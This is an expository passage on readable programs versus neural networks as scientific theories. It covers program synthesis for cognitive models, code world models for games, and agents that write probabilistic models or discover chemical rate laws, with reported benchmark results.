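### Restricted and general languages

General-purpose languages have a wide reach, but no method can answer certain questions about every program written in them. The best-known example is whether a program will ever finish. Suppose someone wrote a checker called `finishes` that always got this right. Someone else could then write:

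```
def contrary():
    if finishes(contrary):
        while True:
            pass
```

This program loops forever if the checker returns "yes" and finishes immediately if it returns "no". The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist. Computer scientists call such questions *undecidable*. Whether two programs always give the same output is also undecidable.

Restricted languages can avoid this problem. For example, two logical formulas with ten on/off inputs, like those in ReplaySCM, can be compared on all 1,024 possible inputs. But restricted languages can't express some theories, such as the Stan models that SafeStan rejects.

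Restrictions also make programs easier to find. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes BACON, an early system that rediscovered scientific laws by looking for constant ratios, products and differences in numerical data. Such a search could find Kepler's third law, for example. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and its year is 11.9 times as long, so the square of the year divided by the cube of the distance is about 1 for both planets. But the search only succeeds if someone has already supplied distance and time as variables. King considers it an unsolved problem how a machine could invent concepts that its designers didn't specify.

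*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses a restricted language to model mistakes on ARC, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a hidden rule changes them, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The language has ready-made operations such as rotating a shape or finding the least common colour.

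For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a program for the correct rule. The researchers kept an edited program only if it produced exactly that answer. In one puzzle, the odd shape out should turn red and the rest blue. The most common mistake matched a program that turned the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits two of the three examples.

The search found programs for 49% of people's wrong attempts and for 51% to 63% of wrong attempts by two AI reasoning models, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. On average, the programs for people's mistakes were about three line edits away from the correct program. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, they were 19% shorter than those solutions. The editing procedure itself tends to shorten programs, but only by 5% when the researchers applied it to correct answers.

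Because the language is small, LeGris and colleagues could also try every one-line edit to the human-written programs, more than 16 million. These edits reproduced 26% of the wrong attempts on those puzzles, compared with 52% for the language model's proposals. Many mistakes take several edits to reproduce, and there are soon too many combinations to try them all.

These percentages don't measure prediction, because the language model saw each wrong answer before writing a program for it. A whole grid is hard to match by accident, but two different programs matched the median mistake, so the person may have followed either rule or neither. The mistakes without a program may need more edits or an operation that the programming language lacks, or the person may not have followed a rule at all.

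### Programs and networks predicting the same choices

Studies of how people and animals learn from rewards allow a more direct comparison with neural networks. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to evolve programs that predict the choices of three species. The programs beat the best existing cognitive models for each species, but neural networks often beat those models too. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared evolved programs with both existing cognitive models and neural networks.

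In their five datasets, a subject repeatedly picks one of a few options and may receive a reward. A program takes the latest choice and reward as input, keeps a memory of earlier ones, and outputs the probability that each option will be chosen next. Its score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the subject's actual choices, so guessing between two options scores 50%. The search used half the subjects in each dataset, and the scores below come from the other half and are given as the program's lead in percentage points.

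| Subjects and task | Lead over the handcrafted model | Lead over the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing among four keys | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats choosing between two ports | 0.50 | No significant difference |
| Fruit flies choosing between two odours | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Monkeys choosing among three images | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| Rats in a task with an intermediate step | 1.4 | 0.17 |

Programs and networks were almost equally accurate on average, but programs did clearly better on the monkey data and networks did clearly better on the human data. The network did worse than even the handcrafted model on the monkey data, probably because the dataset was small, so that result isn't strong evidence against networks. On the human data, the programs closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap between the handcrafted model and the network.

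These programs were faithful by construction but hard to read. They had comments and familiar variable names, but they were repetitive and 2.7 times as long as the handcrafted models. Kasenberg and colleagues also measured their *Halstead effort*, an estimate of how hard code is to understand:

effort = N log₂ η × (η₁ / 2) × (N₂ / η₂)

Here N is the total number of symbols, η is the number of distinct symbols, η₁ is the number of distinct operators, and N₂ and η₂ are the numbers of total and distinct operands. The falling-stone formula, `(2 * height / 9.8) ** 0.5`, has three operators and four operands, all different, so its effort is about 29 if we ignore the brackets. The effort for the evolved programs was 12.7 times that for the handcrafted ones.

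The researchers then evolved simpler programs that had to keep a set share of the improvement over the handcrafted model:

| Minimum share of the improvement | Effort relative to the best-fitting program | Could the researchers understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | Often not fully |
| 75% | 14% | Yes, with moderate effort |
| 50% | 10% | Yes, readily |

The easiest programs to read lose up to half the improvement, which is about 3 percentage points on the human data and 0.25 on the fly data. They still usually beat the handcrafted models and are simpler on average.

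Halstead effort ignores names, so renaming `height` to `v1` wouldn't change it. The researchers therefore had another language model rewrite the simplified programs for readability. To check that the rewriting hadn't changed what a program did, they compared the two versions' outputs on 100 random sequences of ten trials. Matching outputs are good evidence of equivalence but not proof, since no method can prove equivalence for every pair of Python programs.

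One of the findings about people shows what a readable program can offer. Here is a simplified version of the rule:

```
for option in options:
    if option == chosen:
        value[option] = reward
    else:
        value[option] += rate * (recent_average - value[option])
```

The latest reward becomes the value of the chosen option, while the values of the other options move towards the average of recent rewards. A high reward should therefore make someone more likely to repeat their last choice. But once a newer reward has replaced it, the older one affects only the average, so it raises the values of the other options and encourages switching. Kasenberg and colleagues checked the data and found this pattern, which standard models don't predict.

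From reading the code, the researchers first thought that the program updated the chosen option's value gradually, as standard models do. They found this rule only after they tried removing parts of the program and saw that replacing the old value worked.

### When more data favour the less readable program

A difference of one percentage point compounds over many choices. If one program scores 61% and another 60%, the first assigns a sequence of 1,000 choices about 15 million times as much probability as the second.

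A prior that favors shorter programs may not be enough to select the simpler one. Suppose the more accurate program is 1,000 characters longer and the prior penalizes each character by eight bits. If its better fit gains 0.024 bits per choice, it overtakes the simpler program after about 335,000 choices. The length penalty is fixed but the advantage in fit keeps growing, so with enough data nearly all the posterior weight goes to the longer program. Someone who wants a readable theory has to select for readability separately, as Kasenberg and colleagues did by selecting for simplicity among programs that met a minimum fit.

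A model can also be small without being symbolic code. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that networks with one to four units often outperform classical cognitive models. The state of a two-unit network is two numbers, so a researcher can plot how each choice and reward changes it. Such a plot probably wouldn't work for a face recogniser, which needs far more than two numbers to describe a face.

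### Programs with learned components

A program can leave the hard part of a task to a network and keep the rest readable, as the car-park program did with `count_cars`. In the 2025 design for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues allow a theory to specify the parameters of a trained predictor, but call this "a solution of last resort" because the theory wouldn't be compact. They expect the system to prefer a shorter, more abstract theory if one explains the data equally well. If none does, they would still break the problem into many small mechanisms, some of them complicated numerical formulas. A reader could then at least see which variables each mechanism depends on, which is harder with one large network.

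In cognitive science, such hybrids usually need people to specify part of the structure in advance. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this limits their ability to discover new mechanisms.

A learned component can carry a large length penalty. A network with a million parameters at 16 bits each adds 16 million bits to a theory. If its predictions save two bits per photo compared with a handwritten rule, it would need eight million photos to make up for its length.

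But instead of listing the parameters, a theory can include the few hundred lines of code that train the network, and update the network after predicting each photo. The prior then penalises only those lines, though the theory also loses some fit because its early predictions are poor. With enough photos, this theory may well get more weight than either the handwritten rule or the theory that lists the parameters, and the trained network would be just as hard to read. A preference for short theories therefore may not exclude opaque networks. A developer who wants to exclude them would need an explicit rule against training a network inside a theory.

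### Programs in a learned vocabulary

A system can learn its own vocabulary for writing programs instead of using Python. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the Neural Theorizer, which takes pairs of observations from before and after a change and explains each change with a short sequence of symbols, such as 7, 2, 2. The symbols mean nothing at first. A single neural network executes all of them, and during training each symbol comes to stand for a reusable operation, such as moving an object one square to the left.

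Baek and colleagues tested whether these programs capture a rule by having the system infer a program from one pair and apply it to a new starting point. In the simplest test, an object moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Training included a third of the possible combinations of up to three moves, and the test included sequences of up to eight moves. The table shows accuracy at the new starting point.

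| How the system describes a change | Familiar combinations | New combinations | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol for the whole change | 98.3% | 0% | 0% |
| One list of numbers for the whole change | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural Theorizer's sequence of symbols | 91.1% | 93.3% | 84.5% |

The system that used a list of numbers reproduced 97.5% of familiar changes from their original starting points. Its description apparently stored the outcome instead of the rule, like a program with a hard-coded answer.

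Longer programs were harder to find in arithmetic, where the operations were multiplying by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Explaining how 73 became 273,750 takes six steps. After training on a third of the shorter combinations, the Neural Theorizer was right on 3.8% of the longer sequences. Sampling 1,024 candidate programs and taking a majority vote raised this to 52.4%, so the system had mostly learned the operations but had trouble combining them.

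A preference for short programs can also lower accuracy. The Neural Theorizer uses an extra symbol only if the symbol reduces the error by a large enough factor. When Baek and colleagues raised the required factor to 1.2 in one version of the grid test, accuracy on new combinations fell from 97.6% to 16.0%. The system had begun to use single symbols for combined moves, such as left and then down. The penalty counts the symbols in a program but does not measure the complexity of the network that executes them, so the system can shorten its programs by making its vocabulary more complicated.

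The symbols and the shared network together determine the system's predictions, but the symbols explain a prediction only to someone who knows what they do. A researcher can only find out what symbol 7 does by running it on many inputs, as with any other network. On a small grid, they could try each symbol from every square, but they couldn't try a symbol on every possible voice recording. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that the learned operations may not match human concepts or real causes, and they have tested the system only on controlled synthetic tasks.

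### Whether there is a short theory to find

Short theories are less likely to fit the data by luck. There are at most 2ᴸ programs of *L* bits. A program that is wrong at least 10% of the time has at most a 0.9ⁿ chance of getting *n* independent examples right. The chance that any such program of that length fits them all is therefore at most

2ᴸ × 0.9ⁿ

Short programs that fit many examples are unlikely to do so by luck. The chance that any n-bit program with an error rate of at least 10% fits m independent random examples is at most 2^n × 0.9^m. For 100-bit programs and 1,000 examples, this is less than one in a quadrillion. For a network of 16 million bits, the bound doesn't fall below 1 until there are more than 100 million examples, so it gives no guarantee before then. But networks often predict new cases well after training on far fewer examples, so a theory can be reliable without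 being short.

The formula also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples. Bengio and colleagues argue that theories made of separate causal mechanisms should work better when conditions change, since a change to one mechanism can leave the others intact. The Neural Theorizer's success with new combinations supports this, but its test worlds were built from a few reusable operations, which is the structure it is designed to find.

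We also have a general reason to expect that some subjects have no short theory. *On Learning to Think* (2015) points out that most computable objects of a given size can hardly be compressed, because there are relatively few short programs. For example, programs more than ten bits shorter than their output can produce fewer than one in 1,000 strings of *n* bits.

This doesn't show that faces have no short theory, because photos of faces are not random strings. If they had no regularities, a network that learned from some people's photos couldn't recognise anyone else. But a theory could be much shorter than the photos it explains and still be far too long to read.

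A network's success doesn't show that its subject has no short theory. King gives AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, as an example of a network that predicts accurately without an explicit theory. But proteins obey physical laws that people can write down briefly, and the difficulty is calculating with them. Faces and voices are more plausible examples of subjects that need long theories. A theory of sarcasm would have to include how different communities express it, and those conventions probably don't all follow from a few general principles.

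A failed search for a readable program is weak evidence that none exists, because no general method can find the shortest program for a given set of data. Some shorter candidates may run for years, and nobody can always tell whether they will finish. Developers can still measure how much accuracy they lose as programs get simpler, as Kasenberg and colleagues did for reward learning. Until someone finds a readable program that recognises faces well, developers have to choose between a readable program that makes more mistakes and a network they can only test from outside.

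## Situations and questions the program was not written for

A readable program that makes more mistakes than a neural network may still include every factor that matters. The problem is more serious when the answer depends on a factor the program leaves out.

### Variables the program doesn't declare

A program can only compute with the variables it declares. If someone calls the falling-stone program with `fall_time(20, wind=5)`, Python stops with an error because the function has no input called `wind`. From the error, the user can learn that the program doesn't cover the question. But someone who wants to know how long a stone takes to sink 20 metres in a lake gets no warning. The program has no input for the water, so they call `fall_time(20)` and get the usual 2.02 seconds.

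Fitting the program to data can make an omission harder to notice. The probabilistic version of the program treats the strength of gravity, *g*, as unknown and allows for timing errors of about 0.1 seconds. Suppose someone uses it on a feather that drifts down at a steady 1.5 metres per second. They time ten drops from a height of 1.5 metres, and each takes about one second. Then:

- The program infers that *g* is 2 × 1.5 ÷ 1² = 3, give or take 0.2.
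- For a drop of 20 metres, it predicts √(2 × 20 ÷ 3) = 3.7 seconds, give or take less than 0.2.
- The feather actually takes 20 ÷ 1.5 = 13.3 seconds.

The program has no variable for air resistance, so a slow fall can only lower its estimate of *g*. Its arithmetic is correct and its prediction is faithful by construction, but the narrow margin of error covers only the uncertainty about *g* and the timing, not the possibility that the formula is wrong.

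### An unknown number of objects

In 2005, Brian Milch and colleagues introduced BLOG (short for Bayesian Logic), a probabilistic language that can be used when the programmer can't list every object in advance. A BLOG program can treat the number of objects as a random quantity. In one of their examples, an urn holds an unknown number of balls, each blue or green. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, and the program infers how many balls there are.

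Suppose the urn is equally likely to hold one ball or two, and nobody misreads a colour. Three blue draws in a row raise the probability of a single ball from 50% to 62%. A blue draw followed by a green one rules out a single ball. The same approach works for a radar operator who sees blips without knowing how many aircraft caused them.

The programmer still decides what kinds of object exist, what properties they have, and how those properties affect the data. The urn program can handle any number of balls, but it has no variable for whether someone repainted a ball between draws. If someone repainted the urn's only ball and it was drawn in both colors, the program would assign probability 1 to the urn holding at least two balls.

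### Writing the rules of a game as code

Games are a good way to measure what such omissions cost, because researchers have the true rules and can compare a program with them.

A *code world model* is a program that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) presented a general framework for writing one with a language model. A language model could also predict each next state itself, but calling it at every step is very slow, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

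Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, built an agent that learns a new game as follows:

1. The agent plays a few games with random moves and records what happens.
2. A language model reads the rules and these records. It writes Python functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state, detect the end of the game and award the points.
3. Each recorded move becomes a test, which the program passes if it reproduces what happened. The language model sees the error messages from failed tests and revises the code until every test passes or a limit is reached.
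4. During a real game, a planner tries out many possible continuations inside the program and picks the move that led to the best results.

The language model doesn't choose moves during the game, so each move follows from the code and the planner's settings. If the code is correct, giving the planner more time brings its play closer to optimal.

Lehrach and colleagues tested the agent on ten games, including four they invented so that the games couldn't have been in the language model's training data. The agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten.

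Five of the games involve hidden information, such as an opponent's cards. For these, the language model also writes a function that guesses the hidden state. The tests check whether each guess could have produced what the player saw, but not whether the guesses have the right probabilities. A function that always guessed the weakest opposing hand consistent with the play would pass, and the planner would greatly overestimate the player's chance of winning.

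### A rule that random play rarely reaches

The recorded games come from random play, so the tests cover only situations that random play reaches. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) looked for a rule that such tests would miss but that would matter in serious play.

The experiment used a chess-like game from Lehrach and colleagues' study, played on a five-by-five board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if neither general has been captured after 100 moves. The tiebreak decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners.

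Planners using four kinds of program then played against an opponent that planned with the true rules. Draws count as half a win.

| Program used for planning | Games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| True rules | 2,400 | 49.5% |
| True rules without the tiebreak | 2,400 | 40.4% |
| Written by GPT-5.4-mini from the full rules | 2,400 | 47.1% |
| Written by GPT-5.4-mini from rules without the tiebreak | 1,080 | 34.5% |

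Without the tiebreak, the program did about nine percentage points worse, even though it was right about at least 98% of the positions its planner visited. GPT-5.4-mini's programs lost even more often, probably because they had other small flaws.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from rules that omitted the tiebreak, and each program was tested on about 40 random games. Nine passed every test, but the tiebreak decided none of their games, so those games contained no evidence of the missing rule. For ten other programs, the tiebreak decided at least one game, and all ten failed.

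If a rule shows up in a share *r* of random games, the chance that *N* games all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. For the tiebreak, this gives:

| Random games in the test | Chance that none shows the tiebreak |
|---|---|
| 10 | 77% |
| 40 | 36% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.6% |

A larger test would therefore catch this omission easily. But if a rule determined the outcome of only one random game in 10,000, a test of 200 games would miss its omission 98% of the time.

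Rejecting a program doesn't supply the missing rule, either. The language models in the study coded the rules in the text but never inferred the tiebreak from examples, even when Aguilar Martín supplied examples chosen to show it.

Rules like this were hard to find. In smaller games with complete rules, programs that passed the random tests were also correct on the positions that competent players reach. Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 reachable tic-tac-toe positions and found no mismatch that could affect play. Of six other rules Aguilar Martín considered adding to games, the two that random play triggered least often had little or no effect on competent play.

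The tiebreak therefore shows that a well-tested program can fail in this way, but not how often this happens. Rare but decisive conditions are easier to think of outside games. For example, a model of a bank's cash flows could predict thousands of ordinary days correctly but be useless during a bank run.

A better test includes the situations in which people will use the program. Aguilar Martín built another small game, Beacon, and a program whose guesses about the hidden state were wrong only in situations that random play almost never reaches. The program passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed four mismatches. This fix takes little effort, but it needs a planner that already plays the real game well, and people facing an unfamiliar situation usually don't have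 one.

### When the rules are complete

If a text states every rule of an environment, a language model can sometimes turn it into a program that reproduces the environment exactly. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) mainly used such programs to generate training data for language models, but also tested them for planning. Several of the researchers work at Quome, which develops the software they tested.

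The planning test used a toy software project in which hurried work left "debt" that later caused bugs. The score after 12 steps was the number of features shipped, minus the number of bugs, minus half the debt.

| How the system chose actions | Score |
|---|---|
| Looked three steps ahead using the generated code | 7.5 |
| Looked three steps ahead using the true environment | 7.5 |
| Followed a rule of thumb | 5.0 |
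| Acted at random | 3.8 |
| Looked two steps ahead, with a language model predicting each state | 0.0 |

The generated code was an exact copy of the true environment, so planning with either gave the same actions. This result comes from one small world with fully stated rules, so it can't show how often a text leaves something out.

The score of 0.0 is harder to interpret. The language model took 86 seconds to plan an episode, compared with 0.03 seconds for the code, so the researchers limited it to two steps. They also treated an action as having no effect when they couldn't parse the model's prediction, so some of the failure may come from formatting rather than bad predictions.

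Schwoebel and colleagues also tested what happens without the rule text. The program generated from the text was right on 100% of their test cases, compared with 43% for the one generated from 1,000 recorded transitions alone. A larger model with 30 billion parameters did no better, at 33%.

The records often did not contain the information that the program was missing. One rule of the project, `bugs += debt // 4`, adds a quarter of the debt, rounded down, to the number of bugs. While the debt is below four, the rule adds no bugs, so a program without it fits the records just as well. Random actions rarely build up much debt, and recording more of them mostly repeats the same few situations.

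Choosing actions deliberately helps identify the right rules. In a further experiment, a program picked actions to distinguish between 108 candidate rule sets and found the right one after 11.2 steps on average. Random actions never identified it in two of the five cases. But the candidates always included the correct rule set, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if all of them were missing a variable.

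Complete rules don't guarantee correct code either. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, accuracy fell from 100% for four interacting rules to 53% for eight, 25% for twelve and 15% for sixteen. Stronger models can probably handle more rules, but someone still has to write down every relevant rule.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games without instructions, so players have to discover what each action does and what the goal is. Their score depends on how many levels they complete and how few actions they use compared with people new to the game.

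Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a coding agent on the benchmark's 25 public games:

- The *text* version keeps a written description of how the game works.
- The *executable* version also maintains a program that simulates the game, along with code for planning.
- The *simplification* version also receives regular prompts to replace special cases in its program with general rules.
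- The *verification* version also has to make its program reproduce every recorded screen exactly, and comes with templates and tools for checking this.

The table shows the average scores out of 100. "High" and "extra high" are settings for how much reasoning the model does.

| Model and reasoning setting | Text | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
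| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a simulator without the other measures lowered the score in three of the four settings. But each version played each game only once per setting, and results could vary a lot between attempts. In one game, the verification version scored 5 and the text version scored 91. That game alone changed the average by 3.4 points, at least as much as many of the differences in the table.

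The verification version came first in all four settings, which is better evidence that checking a program against records helps. But its templates and tools may also contribute to the advantage, and, weighted by price, it used roughly two to three times as many tokens as the text version.

With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the text version had less room to improve. At the highest reasoning setting, it scored 96 and completed all 183 levels, while the verification version scored 98.8. One setting lower, the text version scored 92.3 and the verification version 99. OpenAI released this model after the games became public, so its training data may have included information about some of them.

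Rodionov tested whether it helps to maintain a lasting program of the whole game, not whether it helps to use code at all. All four versions could run Python at any time, so even the text version could write a short script, use it once and throw it away.

In every version, the language model chose the moves and could consult or ignore its simulator. The moves were therefore not faithful by construction to the program, even when the program was correct.

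The benchmark's designers describe the public games as an easier demonstration set and keep other games private to test how well agents generalise. Rodionov had no access to the private games, so the high scores may not carry over to games the model has never seen.

### A new program for each question

Everyday questions, unlike games, have no rules that limit what can matter. Someone predicting who will win a tug-of-war may learn that one athlete has hurt a shoulder and another has had an energy drink, and a program written beforehand is unlikely to have variables for either.

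Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, proposed writing a small program after the question arrives. They call this design a *Model Synthesis Architecture*. It approximates an answer based on everything a person knows with an answer from a program containing only what seems relevant:

P(answer | question, all background knowledge) ≈ P(answer | small program)

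In their version, the language model Llama-3.1-70B writes the program in stages. For the tug-of-war, the stages would go like this:

1. It translates the known facts and the questions into code, such as a condition that Ness's team won the first match. This code can use functions that don't exist yet.
2. It writes down relevant background knowledge in English, for example that strength varies between athletes and that an energy drink affects the match in which someone takes it.
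3. It lists which variables depend on which others.
4. It writes a probabilistic program that defines all these variables and any missing functions.
5. An inference engine runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the known facts, and answers every question from the rest.

In the first three stages, the language model writes several candidates and scores them, and the system keeps the best. In the fourth, the system accepts the first program that runs and returns results. This design's answers are faithful by construction because it runs the program, whereas in FLARE a language model simulated the solver for commonsense questions.

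### Comparing the programs with people

Wong and colleagues compared the system's answers with people's judgments about short stories involving tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story came with eight questions about athletes' strength, their effort or accuracy in particular matches, and the results of future matches. People gave five guesses for each question to show how uncertain they were.

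| Experiment | What the story included | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The relevant variables and how they affect one another | 78 |
| 2 | The names of the main variables, with few details | 80 |
| 3 | As in experiment 2, plus new details that other people had made up | 20 |

In all three experiments, the system's answers generally matched people's answers about as well as one half of the participants' answers matched the other half's. They were closer to people's answers than those Llama gave on its own, with or without written reasoning, except in biathlon, where the methods did about equally well.

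The difference was largest in experiment 3, which introduced details such as injuries and energy drinks. The researchers had also written a program by hand for each sport, but they couldn't use these in experiment 3 because the programs had no variables for the new details.

On its own, Llama seemed to give too much weight to surprising results. If a fast athlete lost once to a slower one, it sometimes reversed its ranking of the two, despite all the other results. A program with separate variables for lasting strength and effort in a single match can attribute the loss to low effort in that match. It also computes the answers to all eight questions from the same assumptions, so they are consistent with each other.

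This is evidence that the system reasons about new details similarly to people, but not that its answers are true, since people can share a mistaken view of how much an energy drink helps. The human data were also noisy, and the researchers didn't compare the system with newer reasoning models. They expect those models to do better on their own but also to write better programs, so it isn't clear whether the system's advantage would last.

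### Deciding what is relevant

The system covers new details because a language model decides which ones to include. Here is a simplified program for a match between Ness, who has had an energy drink, and Kay:

```
def ness_wins():
    ness = sample(normal(50, 10))
    kay = sample(normal(50, 10))
    ness_pull = ness * 1.3     # energy drink
    return ness_pull > kay
```

The factor of 1.3 comes from one of the programs that Llama wrote in the study. Another program multiplied an athlete's strength by 0.7 after a shoulder injury. With the made-up strengths in this example, Ness's chance of winning depends heavily on such choices:

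| What the program includes | Ness's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Strength only | 50% |
| An energy drink that adds 5% | 57% |
| An energy drink that adds 30% | 82% |
| The same drink, and an injury that takes 30% off Kay's strength | 98% |

All four answers are faithful to their programs. A reader who thinks 1.3 is too high can see the number and change it. But if the program leaves out Kay's injury, no line of code shows the omission, so the reader has to notice it by comparing the code with the story. If the story doesn't mention the injury either, the reader has to know about it from somewhere else.

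So the system regains coverage by letting an opaque network choose what matters. As with any generated program, the code doesn't show the reasons for that choice. The system also doesn't test the choice against data, because it accepts the first program that runs.

Wong and colleagues found mistakes of this kind when they read the programs. Some programs didn't compute a canoe team's average speed, even though the background text said that the team's result depends on it. In experiment 3, programs often failed to carry an injury over to later matches until the researchers supplied functions for expressing the order of events. Llama could rearrange pieces of the example programs in its prompt but had trouble inventing new ones, so it could handle more situations than a fixed program, but not all of them.

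Running the whole process several times might reveal an omission if the resulting programs disagree. The researchers ran it ten times per story, but the programs varied too little.

### Noticing that every candidate is wrong

When someone can run experiments, a bad prediction can reveal that something is missing. Murphy's Model Discovery Agent is designed for this situation, which statisticians call *M-open*, meaning that the truth may lie outside the current set of candidate models. It works as follows:

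1. The system compares the best candidate's prediction with the result of a new experiment. It can also check how well the candidate fits all the earlier data.
2. If the error is too large, a language model proposes new candidates. It sees the data and background information and, where available, the current candidates and the pattern of their errors.
3. The system calculates the marginal likelihood of each new candidate, recalculates all the weights and keeps the best candidates. It can repeat the proposals and scoring several times, so the language model can improve a candidate in small steps.
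4. If one candidate has most of the weight and predicts well, the system can drop others to save computation, though it may discard one that would have been useful later.

The comparison in step 1 can show something that the weights can't, which is that even the best candidate is wrong.

In the feather example, the program had used drops of 1.5 metres to infer that *g* was 3. For a drop of 6 metres it would predict 2 seconds, but the feather would take 4. The error is twenty times the expected timing error, so the system would prompt a language model for new candidates, and the model would very likely suggest air resistance.

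But someone has to try the drop of 6 metres, because further drops from 1.5 metres would keep confirming the wrong theory. The system chooses experiments on which its candidate theories disagree, so it has no basis for choosing one if weak gravity is the only candidate. Murphy recommends keeping a varied set of candidates even when one has nearly all the weight, though mainly because this improves the search for new ones.

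### Three reactions

Murphy's chemistry tests show how this can succeed and fail. The agent has to find the formula for a reaction's speed. The table compares its errors on new conditions with those of LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier method, for three reactions after 15 experiments. An error of 0.05 or less counts as a pass.

| True behaviour of the reaction | Model Discovery Agent | LLM-AutoSciLab |
|---|---|---|
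| The rate levels off as the concentration rises | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| The same, but an inhibitor slows the reaction and temperature changes its speed | 0.033 | 0.750 |
| The rate follows a power of the concentration | 0.115 | 0.018 |

For the simplest reaction, the agent found the true formula. For the reaction with an inhibitor, it found the true formula multiplied by three extra factors, one each for a second ingredient, the product and the acidity. None of these affects the real reaction. The predictions still passed, so the extra factors probably had little effect under the test conditions. But someone who read the formula would wrongly conclude that all three influence the reaction.

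The earlier method's formula for the same reaction raised the temperature to the power of 25.8 and multiplied the result by a constant of about 10⁻⁶⁹. The formula is short enough to read, but it does not predict well or describe the chemistry.

On the third reaction, the Model Discovery Agent failed. With the enzyme's amount and other constants left out, the two formulas are:

- true rate: Cᵃ
- proposed rate: Cⁿ / (Kⁿ + Cⁿ)

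Here *C* is the concentration, and *a*, *n* and *K* are constants. When *C* is far below *K*, the proposed rate is almost proportional to Cⁿ, so the two formulas can be nearly indistinguishable. At high concentrations the proposed rate levels off, while the true rate keeps rising. LLM-AutoSciLab did better in this case because it again proposed a product of powers, which happened to be the right form.

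These three examples come from a benchmark of 57 reactions, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs. Murphy's overall comparison with the baselines scores predictions on new experiments, not whether the agent found the true mechanism, because different mechanisms can make similar predictions.

The agent can also invent variables that nobody measures, such as hidden compartments in a model of blood glucose that delay the effect of an input. But the experimenter still decides what the agent can change and record. In the chemistry tests, it can vary only four concentrations, the amount of enzyme, the temperature and the acidity. If a reaction also depended on the light in the room, the agent might notice that repeated experiments gave different results, and could add a hidden variable to account for them. But it could not find out that the variable was light unless someone gave it a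 light sensor or control of the lighting.
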